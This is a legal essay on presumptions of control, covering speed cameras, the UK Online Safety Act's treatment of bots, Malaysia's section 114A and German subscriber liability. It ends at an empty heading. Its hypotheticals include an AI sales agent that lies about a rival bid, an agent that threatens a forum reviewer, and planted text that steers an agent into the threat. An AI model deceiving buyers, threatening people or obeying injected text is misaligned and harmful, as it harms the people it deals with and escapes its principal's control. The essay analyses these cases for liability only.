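# Presumptions of control over autonomous software: who the law treats as in charge, and what evidence can rebut it

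## What a presumption of control is and how one is rebutted

A presumption of control is a legal rule under which a court treats a person as in charge of something, such as a car, an online account or a trading program, because the other side has proved an easier fact, usually that the person owns or registered it. Legislators use such rules when the person who acted is hard to identify and the registered person is easy to find. Software that acts while nobody is watching makes the person responsible even harder to identify. Lawmakers in online safety, securities trading, drone regulation and bot disclosure have used different legal devices to decide who answers for such software. These devices are older than the software, and their use with speed cameras shows how they work.

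Under Washington State Legislature rules, a speed safety camera may photograph only the vehicle and its plate, and the image must not reveal the driver's face. The state can therefore prove which car was speeding and who owned it, but the photograph cannot prove who was driving. A separate provision, the Washington State Legislature's *Safety camera infractions* (2024), creates a presumption about who was in control. If the state proves that a car broke the speed limit and that Ann was its registered owner, Ann is presumed to have been "the person in control of the vehicle". She can overcome the presumption only by stating under oath that the car was stolen or was in the care, custody or control of someone else.

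The state must prove the *basic fact* (the speeding car is registered to Ann), and the law then assumes the *presumed fact* (Ann was in control of it). What Ann must do to rebut the presumption depends on which of two burdens it shifts to her. If it shifts the *burden of production*, she must bring some evidence that she was not in control, or she loses the point without the court weighing the evidence. If it shifts the *burden of persuasion*, she must convince the court that she was not in control, and she loses the point if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under the Washington provision, Ann must make a statement under oath to rebut the presumption, but the wording leaves open whether a judge who doubts her statement must still accept it.

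### Five devices that look alike

Courts have used the word "presumption" loosely, and the evidence scholar Broun cites an author who listed eight senses of it. Questions of control require distinguishing five devices, because the accused party can argue very different things under each.

| Device | How it would apply to Ann's speeding car | What Ann may still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Deeming rule (or conclusive presumption) | If Ann owned the car, the law treats her as the driver whatever the evidence | That she did not own it, or that a listed exception covers her |
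| Rebuttable presumption | If Ann owned the car, the court must find that she drove unless she answers with evidence | That she did not own it, or that someone else drove |
| Permitted inference | The court may conclude from ownership that she drove, and is free not to | That the inference is weak, even if she brings no evidence |
| Non-transferable duty | Ann must see that something happens, such as the naming of the driver, whoever does the work | That the duty never fell on her, that she met it, or that a statutory excuse applies |
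| Ordinary burden of proof | The state must prove that Ann drove | Anything, or nothing at all: she may simply say that the proof falls short |

Under Section 64 of the UK's *Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988*, when the police fix a penalty notice to a vehicle and the owner ignores the follow-up notice, the prosecution may proceed against the owner, and the court must conclusively presume that the owner was the driver. The rule applies even where the owner is a company, which cannot drive, so it is not a finding about who drove. More generally, according to North Dakota's commentary on its evidence rules, on the North Dakota Courts website, conclusive presumptions are "not presumptions at all" but statements of substantive law.

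Section 68 of the *Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988*, in its 2008 version, presumes that the owner was the registered keeper, but allows the defence to prove that somebody else kept the vehicle. The presumption that the owner was the driver is conclusive, and its only exception is for a vehicle in another person's possession without the accused's consent. A registered keeper who had already sold the car can therefore avoid liability, but one who had lent it to a friend cannot.

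A few words can turn a permitted inference into a rebuttable presumption. An inference only satisfies the claimant's burden of production. The evidence handbook on vLex, a legal database, gives the example of *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine that some accidents suggest negligence by their nature, which permits a finding of negligence without compelling one. A Florida trial judge told jurors that they could infer a motorcyclist's negligence unless he proved otherwise. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that an appeal panel held the instruction wrong and ordered a new trial. The phrase "unless he proved otherwise" turned a permission to infer into a burden on the defendant.

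A non-transferable duty needs no assumption about who acted. British law requires a vehicle's keeper to tell the police who was driving it, normally within 28 days. In *Lynes v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), a camera caught a Volkswagen at 81 mph on a 70 mph road, and the police wrote to the married couple who were its registered keepers. The couple later told the magistrates that they had forwarded the request to an employee responsible for the car. The magistrates still convicted them both and fined each £525. In the High Court, the couple argued only that a joint notice was invalid, and lost. One of the two judges wondered whether each keeper had a duty to *ensure* that the police got the information, which is a good short description of a non-transferable duty.

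Such a duty must still fall on the right person, and the law can excuse a failure to meet it. The ICLR law report of *Director of Public Prosecutions v Micura* (2025) records a ruling that "the person keeping the vehicle" means whoever had day-to-day care and control of it at the time of the offence, regardless of who is on the register. The keeper has a defence if he shows that he did not know who was driving and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. In *Atkinson v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2011), the judges accepted that a keeper has no general duty to know who is driving at the time, and remarked that this makes it harder to say what the diligence should apply to. According to Casemine's summary, the keeper in that case had let a would-be buyer test-ride a scooter without taking any details.

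### How much evidence rebuts: Thayer and Morgan

American evidence law has two classic views of how strong a rebuttable presumption is. On James Bradley Thayer's view, also called the "bursting bubble" theory, a presumption shifts only the burden of production and disappears once the opponent brings enough evidence. On Edmund Morgan's view, it also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the opponent must convince the court that the presumed fact is untrue.

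The standard illustration, which vLex also uses, is a letter. Proof that the sender mailed it raises a presumption that the addressee received it. If the addressee brings no evidence, the sender wins the point under both theories. Suppose instead that the addressee testifies that nothing came, and the court finds the two sides equally believable. Under Thayer the sender loses, because the sender still has to persuade the court and an even balance is not enough. Under Morgan the addressee loses, because the burden of persuasion has shifted to the addressee. The theories also differ when the testimony is weak. Under Thayer, the addressee needs only evidence from which a reasonable jury *could* find that the letter never arrived, whether or not anyone believes it yet. Even after the presumption is rebutted, a court may still infer receipt from the mailing if it finds the inference natural.

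According to vLex's *Federal Rule 301*, the US Supreme Court proposed a federal rule like Morgan's, but Congress amended it, and courts and commentators now read the result as essentially Thayer's. The current text, in Justia's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, places the burden of producing evidence on the party the presumption is directed against and leaves the burden of persuasion with the party who had it originally. The rule does not apply where a federal statute provides otherwise, so Congress can create stronger presumptions. Among the states, North Dakota chose Morgan's approach, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 302 Presumptions in civil proceedings* provides for both kinds. In England, the judges in *Lynes* required keepers to establish their statutory defences on the balance of probabilities, which is Morgan's position in practice.

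An account holder who is sued over a post may reply that an intruder had taken over the account. Under Thayer, her credible testimony or a login record from an unfamiliar place may be enough to end the presumption. Under Morgan, she has to show that the intrusion probably happened, and she may be unable to do that if the platform holds the records.

### Why criminal law limits presumptions

In a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt, and a presumption against the accused relieves it of proving part of its case. The leading European ruling on how far legislators may go in creating such presumptions is *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), from the European Court of Human Rights. In July 1979 Amosi Salabiaku went to Roissy airport, near Paris, to collect a parcel of food from Zaïre. An airline official showed him a padlocked trunk with no name on it and suggested that he leave it alone because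 it might contain prohibited goods. He took it through the green channel, and customs officers found 10 kg of cannabis beneath a false bottom. Two days later the airline reported that a parcel bearing his name, containing manioc flour and palm oil, had gone to Brussels by mistake.

The Paris Court of Appeal acquitted Salabiaku of importing narcotics, since he might honestly have thought the trunk was his. But it upheld his conviction for the customs offence of smuggling, with a fine of 100,000 francs, because the French Customs Code deemed the person in possession of contraband liable. Read strictly, that was a deeming rule, but French judges had softened it by acquitting an accused who proved *force majeure*, an event outside his responsibility that he could not have avoided, such as the absolute impossibility of knowing what a package contained. Salabiaku could not prove this, because he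 had been warned and could have checked the trunk before claiming it.

The Strasbourg judges unanimously found no breach of the presumption of innocence. They reasoned that presumptions of fact or law exist in every legal system and that the European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid them. States must keep them "within reasonable limits", taking into account what is at stake and the rights of the defence. The conviction stood largely because the French courts had weighed the evidence instead of applying the presumption automatically. They had even identified a certain element of intent, which the law did not require. The test therefore depends on what the accused could actually argue, not on how the rule is labelled. It still applies, and the court's guide, *Presumption of innocence* (2025), lists legal presumptions among the matters that the Convention right covers.

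Car owners have since challenged these presumptions, with mixed results. In *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004), which Lexploria summarises, an owner had to pay a traffic fine although he had given the authorities the driver's name and address. The court declared his complaint inadmissible. Dutch law did excuse owners who showed that someone had used the car against their will. In *Krumpholz v. Austria* (2010), the car's keeper won. An Austrian authority had fined him 180 euros for speeding. According to the judgment text on HRR Strafrecht, it concluded that he was the driver because he refused to say who was. The Human Rights Law Centre's *‘Deeming’ Traffic Offences Breaches Right to Presumption of Innocence and Silence* reads the ruling as casting doubt on any provision that deems a car's owner to have committed the offence. That reading seems too broad given *Falk*. The Dutch statute made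 the owner liable for the fine, whereas the Austrian authority found as a fact that the man was the driver, on little more than his silence.

American courts are arguing over the same point. In March 2026 a Broward County judge, Steven DeLuca, dismissed a red-light camera citation, ruling that Florida's statute "impermissibly shifts the burden of proof to the accused", as Mid Bay News' *This Bombshell Ruling Could End Red Light Cameras in Florida* reports. According to WFTV, he classed such cases as "quasi-criminal" and so required proof beyond reasonable doubt of who was driving. The order decides only that citation, but Washington's presumption has much the same structure, so the reasoning would reach well beyond Florida if higher courts adopted it.

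### Four senses of control

Every rule so far presumes either that a person drove or that a person was "in control", and "in control" can mean at least four things. A firm that owns a delivery van can have control in all four senses, even though the driver picks the speed and the lane. Its dispatcher decides where the van goes (*choosing the goal*). It fits a speed limiter and forbids the driver to use motorways (*limiting the means*). It can telephone the driver or disable the engine remotely (*being able to stop*). It also collects the delivery fee (*taking the benefit*).

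Legislators have relied on several of these. "Day-to-day care and control", the phrase in *Micura*, is mostly about limiting and stopping. The French Customs Code also covered benefit, through a separate article on persons "with an interest in the offence". Theft is such a clear excuse because it rules out all four. The owner of a stolen van did not choose the trip, limit it or earn anything from it, and probably could not stop it. Lending rules out only some of them, which may be why Washington excuses the lender while the British and Dutch rules do not.

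The basic fact that triggers a presumption can also be completely misleading. In *Romet v. the Netherlands*, a man paid fines for offences he had not committed because a large number of cars were registered in his name. The authorities also stopped his welfare benefits because anyone with so many vehicles seemed able to support himself.

### From fixed rules to AI agents

The four senses of control rarely separate for long in a car, since someone is always driving it, but they can in software, to a degree that depends on the kind of software. A *bot* is a program that runs an online account or posts content automatically, though statutes define the word differently. A simple bot follows fixed rules, such as posting a message at nine or sending a link to anyone who types a certain word. Whoever wrote the rules chose both the goal and the means, and can tell in advance what the bot will do.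 A *trading algorithm* is a program that decides whether, when and at what price to place orders in a market. Many also follow fixed rules, but they react to prices nobody knows in advance, at a speed no person can follow, so a firm may know its rules thoroughly and still not know its next trade.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a browser or an email account. Suppose Ann tells one to sell her car for the best price it can get. It writes the advertisement, answers enquiries, and falsely tells one buyer that there is a rival bid. Ann chose the goal and benefits from the sale. She could perhaps have stopped the agent if she had been reading its messages. But she did not choose the lie, and nobody wrote it into the code. The wording came from a model that a developer trained, Ann's instruction, and whatever the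 agent had read while working, which might include text that a stranger planted to steer it.

Inferring a speeding car's driver from the register rests on ordinary experience. According to the *Lynes* judgment, the registered keeper is the person most likely to have been keeping and driving the vehicle. The inference for a fixed-rule bot takes more steps but is nearly as strong. If the account is Ann's, she probably set up the bot, and if she set it up, she chose what it posts. With an agent the last step is weaker, because setting the system going is no longer good evidence of having chosen a particular act. Owning the account is still decent evidence that Ann set the goal, stood to gain and could switch the agent off. A presumption that she could have stopped the act will therefore be true more often, and be harder for her to rebut, than a presumption that she did it, which will be wrong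 or easy to rebut in quite ordinary cases.

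## Online safety law: the person "assumed to control the bot"

Speed-camera rules hold a specific person, the registered owner, responsible for the car. The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* instead uses an assumption about control to help companies judge whether a bot's post is illegal. The Act requires the companies that run social networks, forums and search engines, which it calls *providers*, to deal with illegal material on their services. Whether a post is illegal often depends on what its author intended, and a bot has no intentions. A provider judging a bot's post must therefore consider the conduct and state of mind of "a person who may be assumed to control the bot or tool". The provider need not identify that person, and a wrong assumption does not convict anyone.

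### Four provisions on bots and machines

Control, or the lack of it, matters at several points in the Act, with different results.

| Provision | What triggers it | Legal result | What takes a case outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 55(4)(b) | A bot's functions include interacting with users' content | The bot counts as a user, so the Act covers its posts | The provider controls the bot, or someone does so on its behalf |
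| Section 59(12) | A bot or other automated tool generated the content | The content can still amount to an offence | Nothing, though the provider must still find the other elements of the offence |
| Section 192(7) | A provider has to judge whether a bot's content is illegal | The provider assesses the conduct and mind of an assumed controller | The provider knows who the actual controller is |
| Section 226(10) and (11) | A machine generates an internet service | Whoever controls the machine counts as the provider | Somebody else controls the machine |

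Section 55 defines the material that the Act regulates on social networks and forums as content that one user generates, uploads or shares and that other users may encounter. If Ann uses a scheduling program to post her advertisements at nine each morning, subsection (4)(a) treats the advertisements as hers. Subsection (4)(b) counts the bot as a user. This is a deeming rule, so a provider cannot escape its duties by arguing that a program is not a person. It matters only whether the provider controls the bot, not who else might. Emails and text messages fall outside the definition, so an agent's threat is regulated if the agent posts it on a forum but not if the agent emails it.

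Under section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, illegal content is content that "amounts to a relevant offence", and the offences include terrorism, child abuse, fraud and harassment. People commit these offences through conduct such as using words or publishing an image. A provider could argue that there was no such conduct by anyone when a program composed and posted the text. Section 59(12) rules out that argument, but it covers only conduct. For the state of mind, it refers to section 192(7).

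Section 192 sets out how a provider must judge whether content is illegal, using all the relevant information reasonably available to it. The provider must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the mental one, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed. For a bot's content, subsection (7) applies both tests to the person assumed to control the bot, or to the actual controller if the provider knows who that is.

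This resembles Washington's presumption about car owners, but Washington presumes that a known owner was in control, whereas section 192(7) assumes only that somebody controls the bot, without identifying who. That assumption works like a deeming rule, since the subsection offers no alternative for a bot that nobody controls. The provider must still infer the controller's guilty mind from the evidence. Learning who really controls the bot does not rebut the assumption, because the provider then applies the same tests to that person. There is also no opponent and no hearing, so nobody carries a burden of production or persuasion, and the assumption is not a rebuttable presumption in the strict sense.

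Section 226 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* determines who owes the Act's duties. The provider of a social network is normally the entity that has control over who can use it. Where a machine generates the service, the provider is the entity that controls the machine, "and that entity alone", or the individuals who control it if no entity does. If Ann tells an agent to set up a forum for Volkswagen owners and it launches one overnight, she is probably the provider on either test, with a duty to assess the risks of a site she has never looked at. Unlike the imagined controller in section 192, Ann is a real person with legal obligations, and she can avoid them only by showing that she lacks the relevant control.

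Subsection (15) is stricter still. For some services that are neither social networks nor search engines, a person who makes an automated tool available counts as controlling whatever content it generates, so the supplier cannot deny control by arguing that the output was unpredictable.

### Ofcom's definition of a bot

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Act and advises providers on how to apply section 192. Its current advice is version 3.0 of the *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*, published on 25 June 2026. A provider first decides whose conduct and state of mind to assess. This is usually the person who posted the content, but some offences also cover people who only view it. The provider does not necessarily need to know who the person is. Ofcom gives the example of a user who says that someone has hacked their account. The post may still be illegal, "since the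 person who hacked it would be the user posting the content".

Theft is a car owner's best excuse, but a claim that the account was hacked does not keep a post up, because the provider is judging the post and not the account holder. Whether the account was hacked matters only in proceedings against the account holder.

Ofcom defines a bot as software "programmed by a person to carry out a specific or predefined task", with no human intervening. Its harmless examples are bots that post weather forecasts, copy a user's posts to other services or answer a brand's customers out of hours, and it also mentions bots that spread spam and phishing messages. Ofcom says "Bots are not alive, so cannot commit offences", then restates the rule about the person assumed to control the bot.

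Ofcom's definition suits fixed-rule bots better than AI agents, whose wording nobody decides in advance. An agent probably still falls under the Act, because the Act's phrase "bot or other automated tool" is broader than Ofcom's definition. But an agent's posts are weaker evidence of what its controller had in mind.

Ofcom's consultation *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (November 2023) proposed the same definition. Ofcom expected the inference about a bot's controller to be "fairly straightforward", because the analysis would differ little between someone posting directly and someone posting through a bot. Its one exception was foreign interference. That offence requires conduct for or on behalf of a foreign power, so a provider may need to know who is really behind the bot. Ofcom saw no such difficulty with a bot that glorifies a known terrorist organisation, because the provider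 could judge the post by its content alone.

Another assumption in the consultation, that users know the nature of what they upload, fits agents even less well. Several offences require a person to have known what the content was, and Ofcom thought it reasonable to infer that knowledge. It made the same inference about forwarded material, although it was aware of research suggesting that a significant minority of users do not look at what they forward. People who delegate their posting to an agent, largely to save effort, may read none of it.

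### An agent that threatens a reviewer

Suppose Ben sells bicycle lights and tells an AI agent to get members of a cycling forum interested in them. He gives it an account called BrightLane and tells it to be friendly. Carla, a member, writes that her lights failed after a week. The agent replies that she will regret it if the review is still up tomorrow, and that it knows her route home. Ben did not ask the agent to threaten anyone and is asleep when it sends the message. Carla reports the message.

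The forum's provider now knows about the message, and its systems must swiftly take down any illegal content it knows of. The Act covers the reply even though software wrote it, either because Ben applied the agent as his tool or because the agent interacts with users' posts and the forum does not control it. If the moderator can see only that BrightLane behaves like a bot, they must assume someone controls it and ask what a person who had a bot send those words to a critic would have meant. The natural answer is that the person meant to frighten her. Context can suggest otherwise, and Ofcom reminds moderators that friends sometimes threaten each other as a joke. But Carla and BrightLane are strangers, and her report is some evidence of alarm. Nothing suggests a defence. The moderator therefore has reasonable grounds to treat the message as illegal, which is a lower standard than proof beyond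 reasonable doubt, and the message must be taken down.

Ben loses only his post. According to Ofcom, a finding that content is illegal has "no criminal implications for the user", and the provider has no duty to report the content to the authorities unless it involves child sexual exploitation or abuse. To convict Ben, a prosecutor would have to prove that he committed an offence himself. His company is not criminally liable either, because under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* an organisation commits an offence when a senior manager commits one while acting within the scope of their authority, and no manager has done so here.

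The decision depends on the supposed intentions of an imaginary person, who cannot be heard. Section 192 does not require the provider to consult Ben either, although the Act has separate duties on complaints procedures through which a user may object afterwards. This is modestly unfair when the only consequence is the loss of a post, but it would be seriously unfair if a fine followed, since the test in *Salabiaku* depends partly on what is at stake.

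### When the real controller meant no harm

Ben wakes up, finds the message gone and writes to the forum, attaching his instructions and the agent's log. The provider now knows who controls the agent and must apply the tests to him. Ofcom lists the most common mental elements as intent, recklessness, dishonesty and knowledge. Ben did not intend to threaten anyone. He was not reckless in the usual English sense either, which requires recognising a risk and going ahead anyway. If the provider accepts his account, an element of the offence is missing, so the message is not illegal content. The provider's duty to remove it then ends, although the words are the same and Carla is just as frightened.

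If an employee of Ben's had written the message, the employee's own intention would have been enough. An agent cannot take the employee's place, because on Ofcom's reading a bot cannot commit an offence.

Section 192 narrows the gap because a provider needs only reasonable grounds to infer a guilty mind, and it may still have them after reading Ben's letter. If the log looks incomplete, for instance, the provider might reasonably infer that he had removed an instruction to intimidate critics. On Thayer's view, credible contrary evidence ends a presumption, but here the provider must treat the message as illegal for as long as the grounds remain. The rule for defences is more generous, since a message falls outside the definition of illegal content if there are reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed. Ben does not benefit from that rule, because his claim that the agent acted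 by itself denies the mental element and is not a separate defence.

Ben also cannot plead ignorance once he has read the threat, because he then knows what his agent may do. If he leaves it running unchanged and it threatens somebody else, a provider could easily infer that he was reckless.

Scottish law may close more of the gap. Ofcom notes that recklessness in Scotland usually depends on what a reasonable person would have realised, and that a provider may apply a Scottish offence even if the poster, the provider and the viewer were all in England. It gives section 38 of the Criminal Justice and Licensing (Scotland) Act 2010, which covers reckless as well as intentional behaviour, as an example of an offence that threatening posts may amount to. It is debatable whether a reasonable seller would have foreseen threats from a promotional agent, but the answer would not depend on whether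 Ben himself foresaw them.

The result changes again if a third party has hijacked the agent. Suppose a stranger who meant harm planted text on the forum that steered the agent into threatening Carla. By analogy with the hacked account, the stranger's state of mind is the relevant one, provided that steering an agent on a single occasion counts as controlling it. The threat would then be illegal content, though an identical threat from an agent that went wrong without outside interference might not be.

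Many moderators will never face these questions. A provider can meet its takedown duty by enforcing terms of service that prohibit everything the law prohibits, and Ofcom assumed in 2023 that most services would work this way. A forum that bans all threatening messages can delete the agent's reply without considering anyone's state of mind. The gap matters mainly for services that remove only what the law requires.

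### Judging posts one at a time

Some critics blame Ofcom for part of this difficulty. In *Ofcom's Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*, a response to the 2023 draft, Lorna Woods objected that the regulator had providers judge illegality item by item. Woods, an internet law professor who helped develop the duty-of-care model behind the Act, argued that the definition of illegal content should serve the Act's duties, which concern the design and operation of a service. A company designing a recommendation system has to think about types of content before any particular post exists, so it cannot consider what each future poster will intend.

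Woods also argued that the Act does not oblige providers to examine the "mental state of each individual disseminator". On this reading, section 59 requires a link between the content and an offence at some stage, so an intimate image posted without consent stays illegal whoever reposts it and whatever their state of mind. Ofcom, by contrast, treats a repost as new content and considers the reposter's state of mind. Woods wanted providers to draw on more evidence, such as the frequency and timing of posts, and to apply the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities.

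The argument is attractive when applied to agents. The forum would ask whether threats against reviewers are a type of content linked to crime and set its filters and rules for automated accounts accordingly, so Ben's innocence would matter much less.

The Online Safety Act Network, which Woods advises, had argued that Ofcom set the threshold as high as a criminal court's. In its decision on the consultation, *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), Ofcom denied this and added that it had no power to depart from the Act, under which a provider needs grounds to infer that "all elements" of an offence are present. Ofcom accepted some kinds of contextual evidence for particular offences. But it would not treat information from behaviour-detection technology as reasonably available, because it was not recommending such technology and had no evidence of its value for inferring illegality.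 This limits the evidence providers are expected to consider about bots, since patterns of posting are among the better signs that an account is automated.

Ofcom has the better reading on single posts, because section 192(7) would be pointless if nobody's state of mind mattered. But "a person who may be assumed to control the bot" describes a type of person, so a provider that does not know who controls the bot already reasons generically, as Woods recommends. It must consider the actual controller only once it knows who that is, which is the situation in which Ben's agent is not caught.

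The wider disagreement continued after the consultation. Woods told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026 that Ofcom's codes had concentrated on takedown systems and age verification, both of which the Act specifically mentions. The remark comes from the transcript, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), which witnesses and members had not yet been able to correct.

### Chatbots and the 2026 amendments

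These rules work best for a bot that posts where other people can see it. A private conversation with a chatbot often falls outside the Act. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a chatbot is unregulated if its users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it does not generate pornography. If users share a chatbot's output on a social network, the law treats it like anything a human wrote, as Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, doubts that the illegal content duties would be easy to apply even to chatbots within the Act's scope.

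In 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. Because of these limits, it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). According to the department, a provider fully within the Act's scope that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

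Parliament responded with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April. Section 248 inserts section 216A into the Online Safety Act. This lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, the serious crimes that the Act lists. Ministers may impose existing duties on providers of AI services, alter definitions and rewrite any provision that mentions a bot or an automated tool, "including section 59(12)". They could therefore also change who is assumed to control a bot under section 192(7).

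The problem of the missing guilty mind would be plainer with a chatbot than with Ben's agent. Suppose a chatbot encourages a distressed user to harm himself. The user did not choose those words, and the company that runs the chatbot, its most obvious controller, never wanted them. Examining the company's intentions might well reveal no offence. Ministers could respond by treating the message as if a human being had knowingly written it.

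Section 216A is broad, but it may not let them go that far. It defines illegal AI-generated content by reference to section 59, as content that amounts to an offence. A chatbot company could argue that a message is not illegal content if nobody had a guilty mind when it was written, and so falls outside the main purpose of the power. The government could answer that the power extends to definitions, and that a person can use a chatbot to commit an offence whatever its maker intended.

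As Osborne Clarke describes, the 2026 Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool that generates child sexual abuse images or one that produces fake intimate images of real people. A prosecutor can then charge the person who made or supplied the tool without proving who controlled it when it produced a particular image.

No regulations under section 216A exist yet. Section 249 requires the Secretary of State to report progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless draft regulations appear first. On 8 December the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a consultation on how to use the power. It covers image, video and audio generators and "tools that act on a user's behalf", a description that fits AI agents. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations later that year.

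## Account holders and internet subscribers: where rebuttal has been tested in court

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a moderator can take a post down without knowing who controls the account. A court needs a defendant before it can award damages or punish someone, and often the only name available is that of the person who registered the account or pays for the internet connection. In Malaysia, Parliament has made that person the presumed publisher. In Germany, judges developed a weaker presumption against internet subscribers whose connections had been used to share films and music. Both presumptions are rebuttable in the strict sense, and courts in both countries have had to decide what is enough to rebut them.

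### Malaysia's section 114A

Malaysia's *Evidence (Amendment) (No. 2) Act 2012* added section 114A to the Evidence Act 1950. According to the bill's explanatory statement, which the International Commission of Jurists reproduces, the section is meant to help identify anonymous people who publish on the internet. A "publication" is any statement or representation shown on a computer screen, including pictures and sound. The section has three separate triggers.

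| Subsection | Basic fact | An innocent person it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | A person's name, photograph or pseudonym appears on the publication, showing them as its owner, host, administrator, editor or sub-editor, or they help in any manner to publish it | The host of a forum where a stranger posts |
| (2) | A person is the registered subscriber of the network service from which the publication originates | A café owner whose customer uses the wifi |
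| (3) | A person has custody or control of the computer from which the publication originates | Someone whose flatmate borrows the laptop |

In each case the law presumes that the person published the content "unless the contrary is proved". Those words shift the burden of persuasion to that person, as Morgan's theory would. In *Peguam Negara Malaysia v. Mkini Dotcom Sdn Bhd & Anor* (2021), the Federal Court of Malaysia confirmed that the other side must first prove the basic fact, and that the person must then rebut the presumption on the balance of probabilities.

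The second trigger applied in *Tong Seak Kan*, a 2014 defamation case described in *Updates on Malaysian cyber crime law* (Foong, 2015). The claimants did not know who had written about them on two blogs, so they sued an unnamed defendant in California. Under a court order, Google traced the blogs to two IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, and Telekom Malaysia matched both to the first defendant's account. This established the basic fact, so the defendant had to prove that he was not the publisher. He could not, and the Malaysian court ordered him to pay RM600,000, then about US$180,000.

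A bare denial does not rebut the presumption either. In the *Husam Musa* case, which Foong also describes, the High Court found too little evidence that the defendant had written a defamatory article. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision because the judge should have applied section 114A and the defendant had offered little beyond his denial.

A defendant can still win by denying the basic fact on which the presumption rests, such as a connection to the account. In the High Court of Malaya's *Pushparajan A/L R. Thachanamoorthy v Chin Wai Yee* (2022), a woman received an iMessage accusing her husband of an affair, and he sued an acquaintance whose name matched the one in the sender's iCloud address. The judge pointed out that many people could share that name. The message showed no photograph or telephone number, and the wife's phone indicated that the sender was not among her contacts,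 although she had saved the defendant's number. Nobody had asked Apple or the communications regulator who owned the address. The claim failed because the husband had not connected the defendant to the account, so the burden never shifted to her.

### What the Malaysiakini judges disagreed about

In the *Mkini* case, the presumed publisher raised a harder defence, that it did not know what was being published. Readers of the news portal Malaysiakini had posted comments implying that the Chief Justice was corrupt. The comments stayed up for three days, until the police alerted the portal and it removed them the same day. The Attorney General applied to have the portal punished for contempt of court and relied on section 114A to treat it as the publisher. The portal answered that it received 2,000 comments a day and could not check each one. It had terms of use, a filter for foul words and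 a way for readers to report comments.

Most of the judges found that this did not rebut the presumption. The editorial team had 65 members, yet none of the ten editors gave evidence that they had not known about the comments. The denial came from a director who took no part in editing, and the majority inferred that at least one editor had known. It also held that a company that designs and controls a platform accepts the risks of running it that way, and must be able to detect offensive comments and remove them quickly. The court fined the portal RM500,000. It cleared the second respondent because nobody had proved that the site showed that person as its owner, host or editor.

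Justice Nallini Pathmanathan dissented. The portal had said in sworn statements that it did not know of the comments, and the Attorney General had brought nothing to contradict this, so in her view one statement was enough to rebut the presumption. She would have made a portal liable only if it knew of an unlawful comment and failed to remove it within a reasonable time. Otherwise, she warned, a court would be inferring both that the portal published the comment and that it intended to.

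The dissent is more persuasive about the evidence, since a presumption that survives uncontradicted sworn testimony is almost irrebuttable. But the majority's complaint about the witness is fair, because someone who wants to prove ignorance should call the person who would have known.

### Proving a negative

Critics of section 114A object that it makes an innocent person prove a negative. Malaysiakini's *'Presumption' in 114A is not 'automatically guilty'* reports the reply of Anselm Charles Fernandis, an official in the Attorney General's Chambers, that prosecutors must still prove the primary facts and would not bring a charge on the presumption alone. These limits protect a person whose only connection to a message is a common name. They do much less for the café owner, because the subscription record immediately proves the primary fact, and the promise about charging does not bind a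 private claimant.

The law firm Thomas Philip, in *The Effect of Section 114A of the Evidence Act 1950*, suggests that a person could instead prove that a third party was using the account, that someone had hacked it, or that it was never theirs. Each is a positive fact, so the task is less hopeless than the objection implies. But the first two require traces of an intruder, and the account holder may be unable to obtain any.

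A prosecution over a post older than section 114A shows what the section changed. In February 2009 somebody posted an offensive remark about the Sultan of Perak in the Sultan's online visitors' book, and it was traced to Rutinin Suhaimin's computer and internet account. Nobody disputed that other people could use both. According to Mondaq's *Rutinin Suhaimin v PP*, the High Court acquitted him because the trial judge had barely considered the defence that someone else could have posted the remark, and had only inferred that he wrote it. An earlier ruling in the case had held that section 114A did not apply to older posts. Had it applied, Rutinin would have had to show that he probably did not write the remark, and showing that others could have written it might not have been enough.

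### Germany's duty to explain

German courts demand less of the subscriber. The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, sets out the steps in the BGH's *Afterlife* (2016). A film company alleged that someone had used the defendant's connection to share *Resident Evil: Afterlife 3D* fourteen times over three days in 2010. It claimed €600 in damages and €506 for its warning letter. The court would decide such a claim as follows:

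1. The claimant has to prove that the subscriber shared the file.
2. If nobody else could use the connection at the time, the court presumes that the subscriber did it.
3. If the subscriber had knowingly let others use the connection, or had not secured it properly, that presumption does not arise. The subscriber must then explain who else had independent access and could have been responsible, after making reasonable inquiries, and must pass on what those inquiries revealed.
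4. If the subscriber gives that explanation, the claimant must again prove who did it. If not, the court may hold the subscriber liable.

The BGH refused to presume guilt from the subscription alone. Ordinary experience identifies a car's keeper as its likely driver, but it does not identify an internet subscriber as the culprit, because people so commonly let others use their connections. The rightholder cannot know who in the household used the connection, so the subscriber has a *secondary burden* to give an account, which does not shift the burden of persuasion.

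The defendant in *Afterlife* said that his wife used the connection from her own computer. She confirmed this but denied sharing the film. The lower court saw no reason to believe her over him, so the film company lost. Under Morgan's theory, the husband would have lost on the same evidence.

### How much a subscriber must find out

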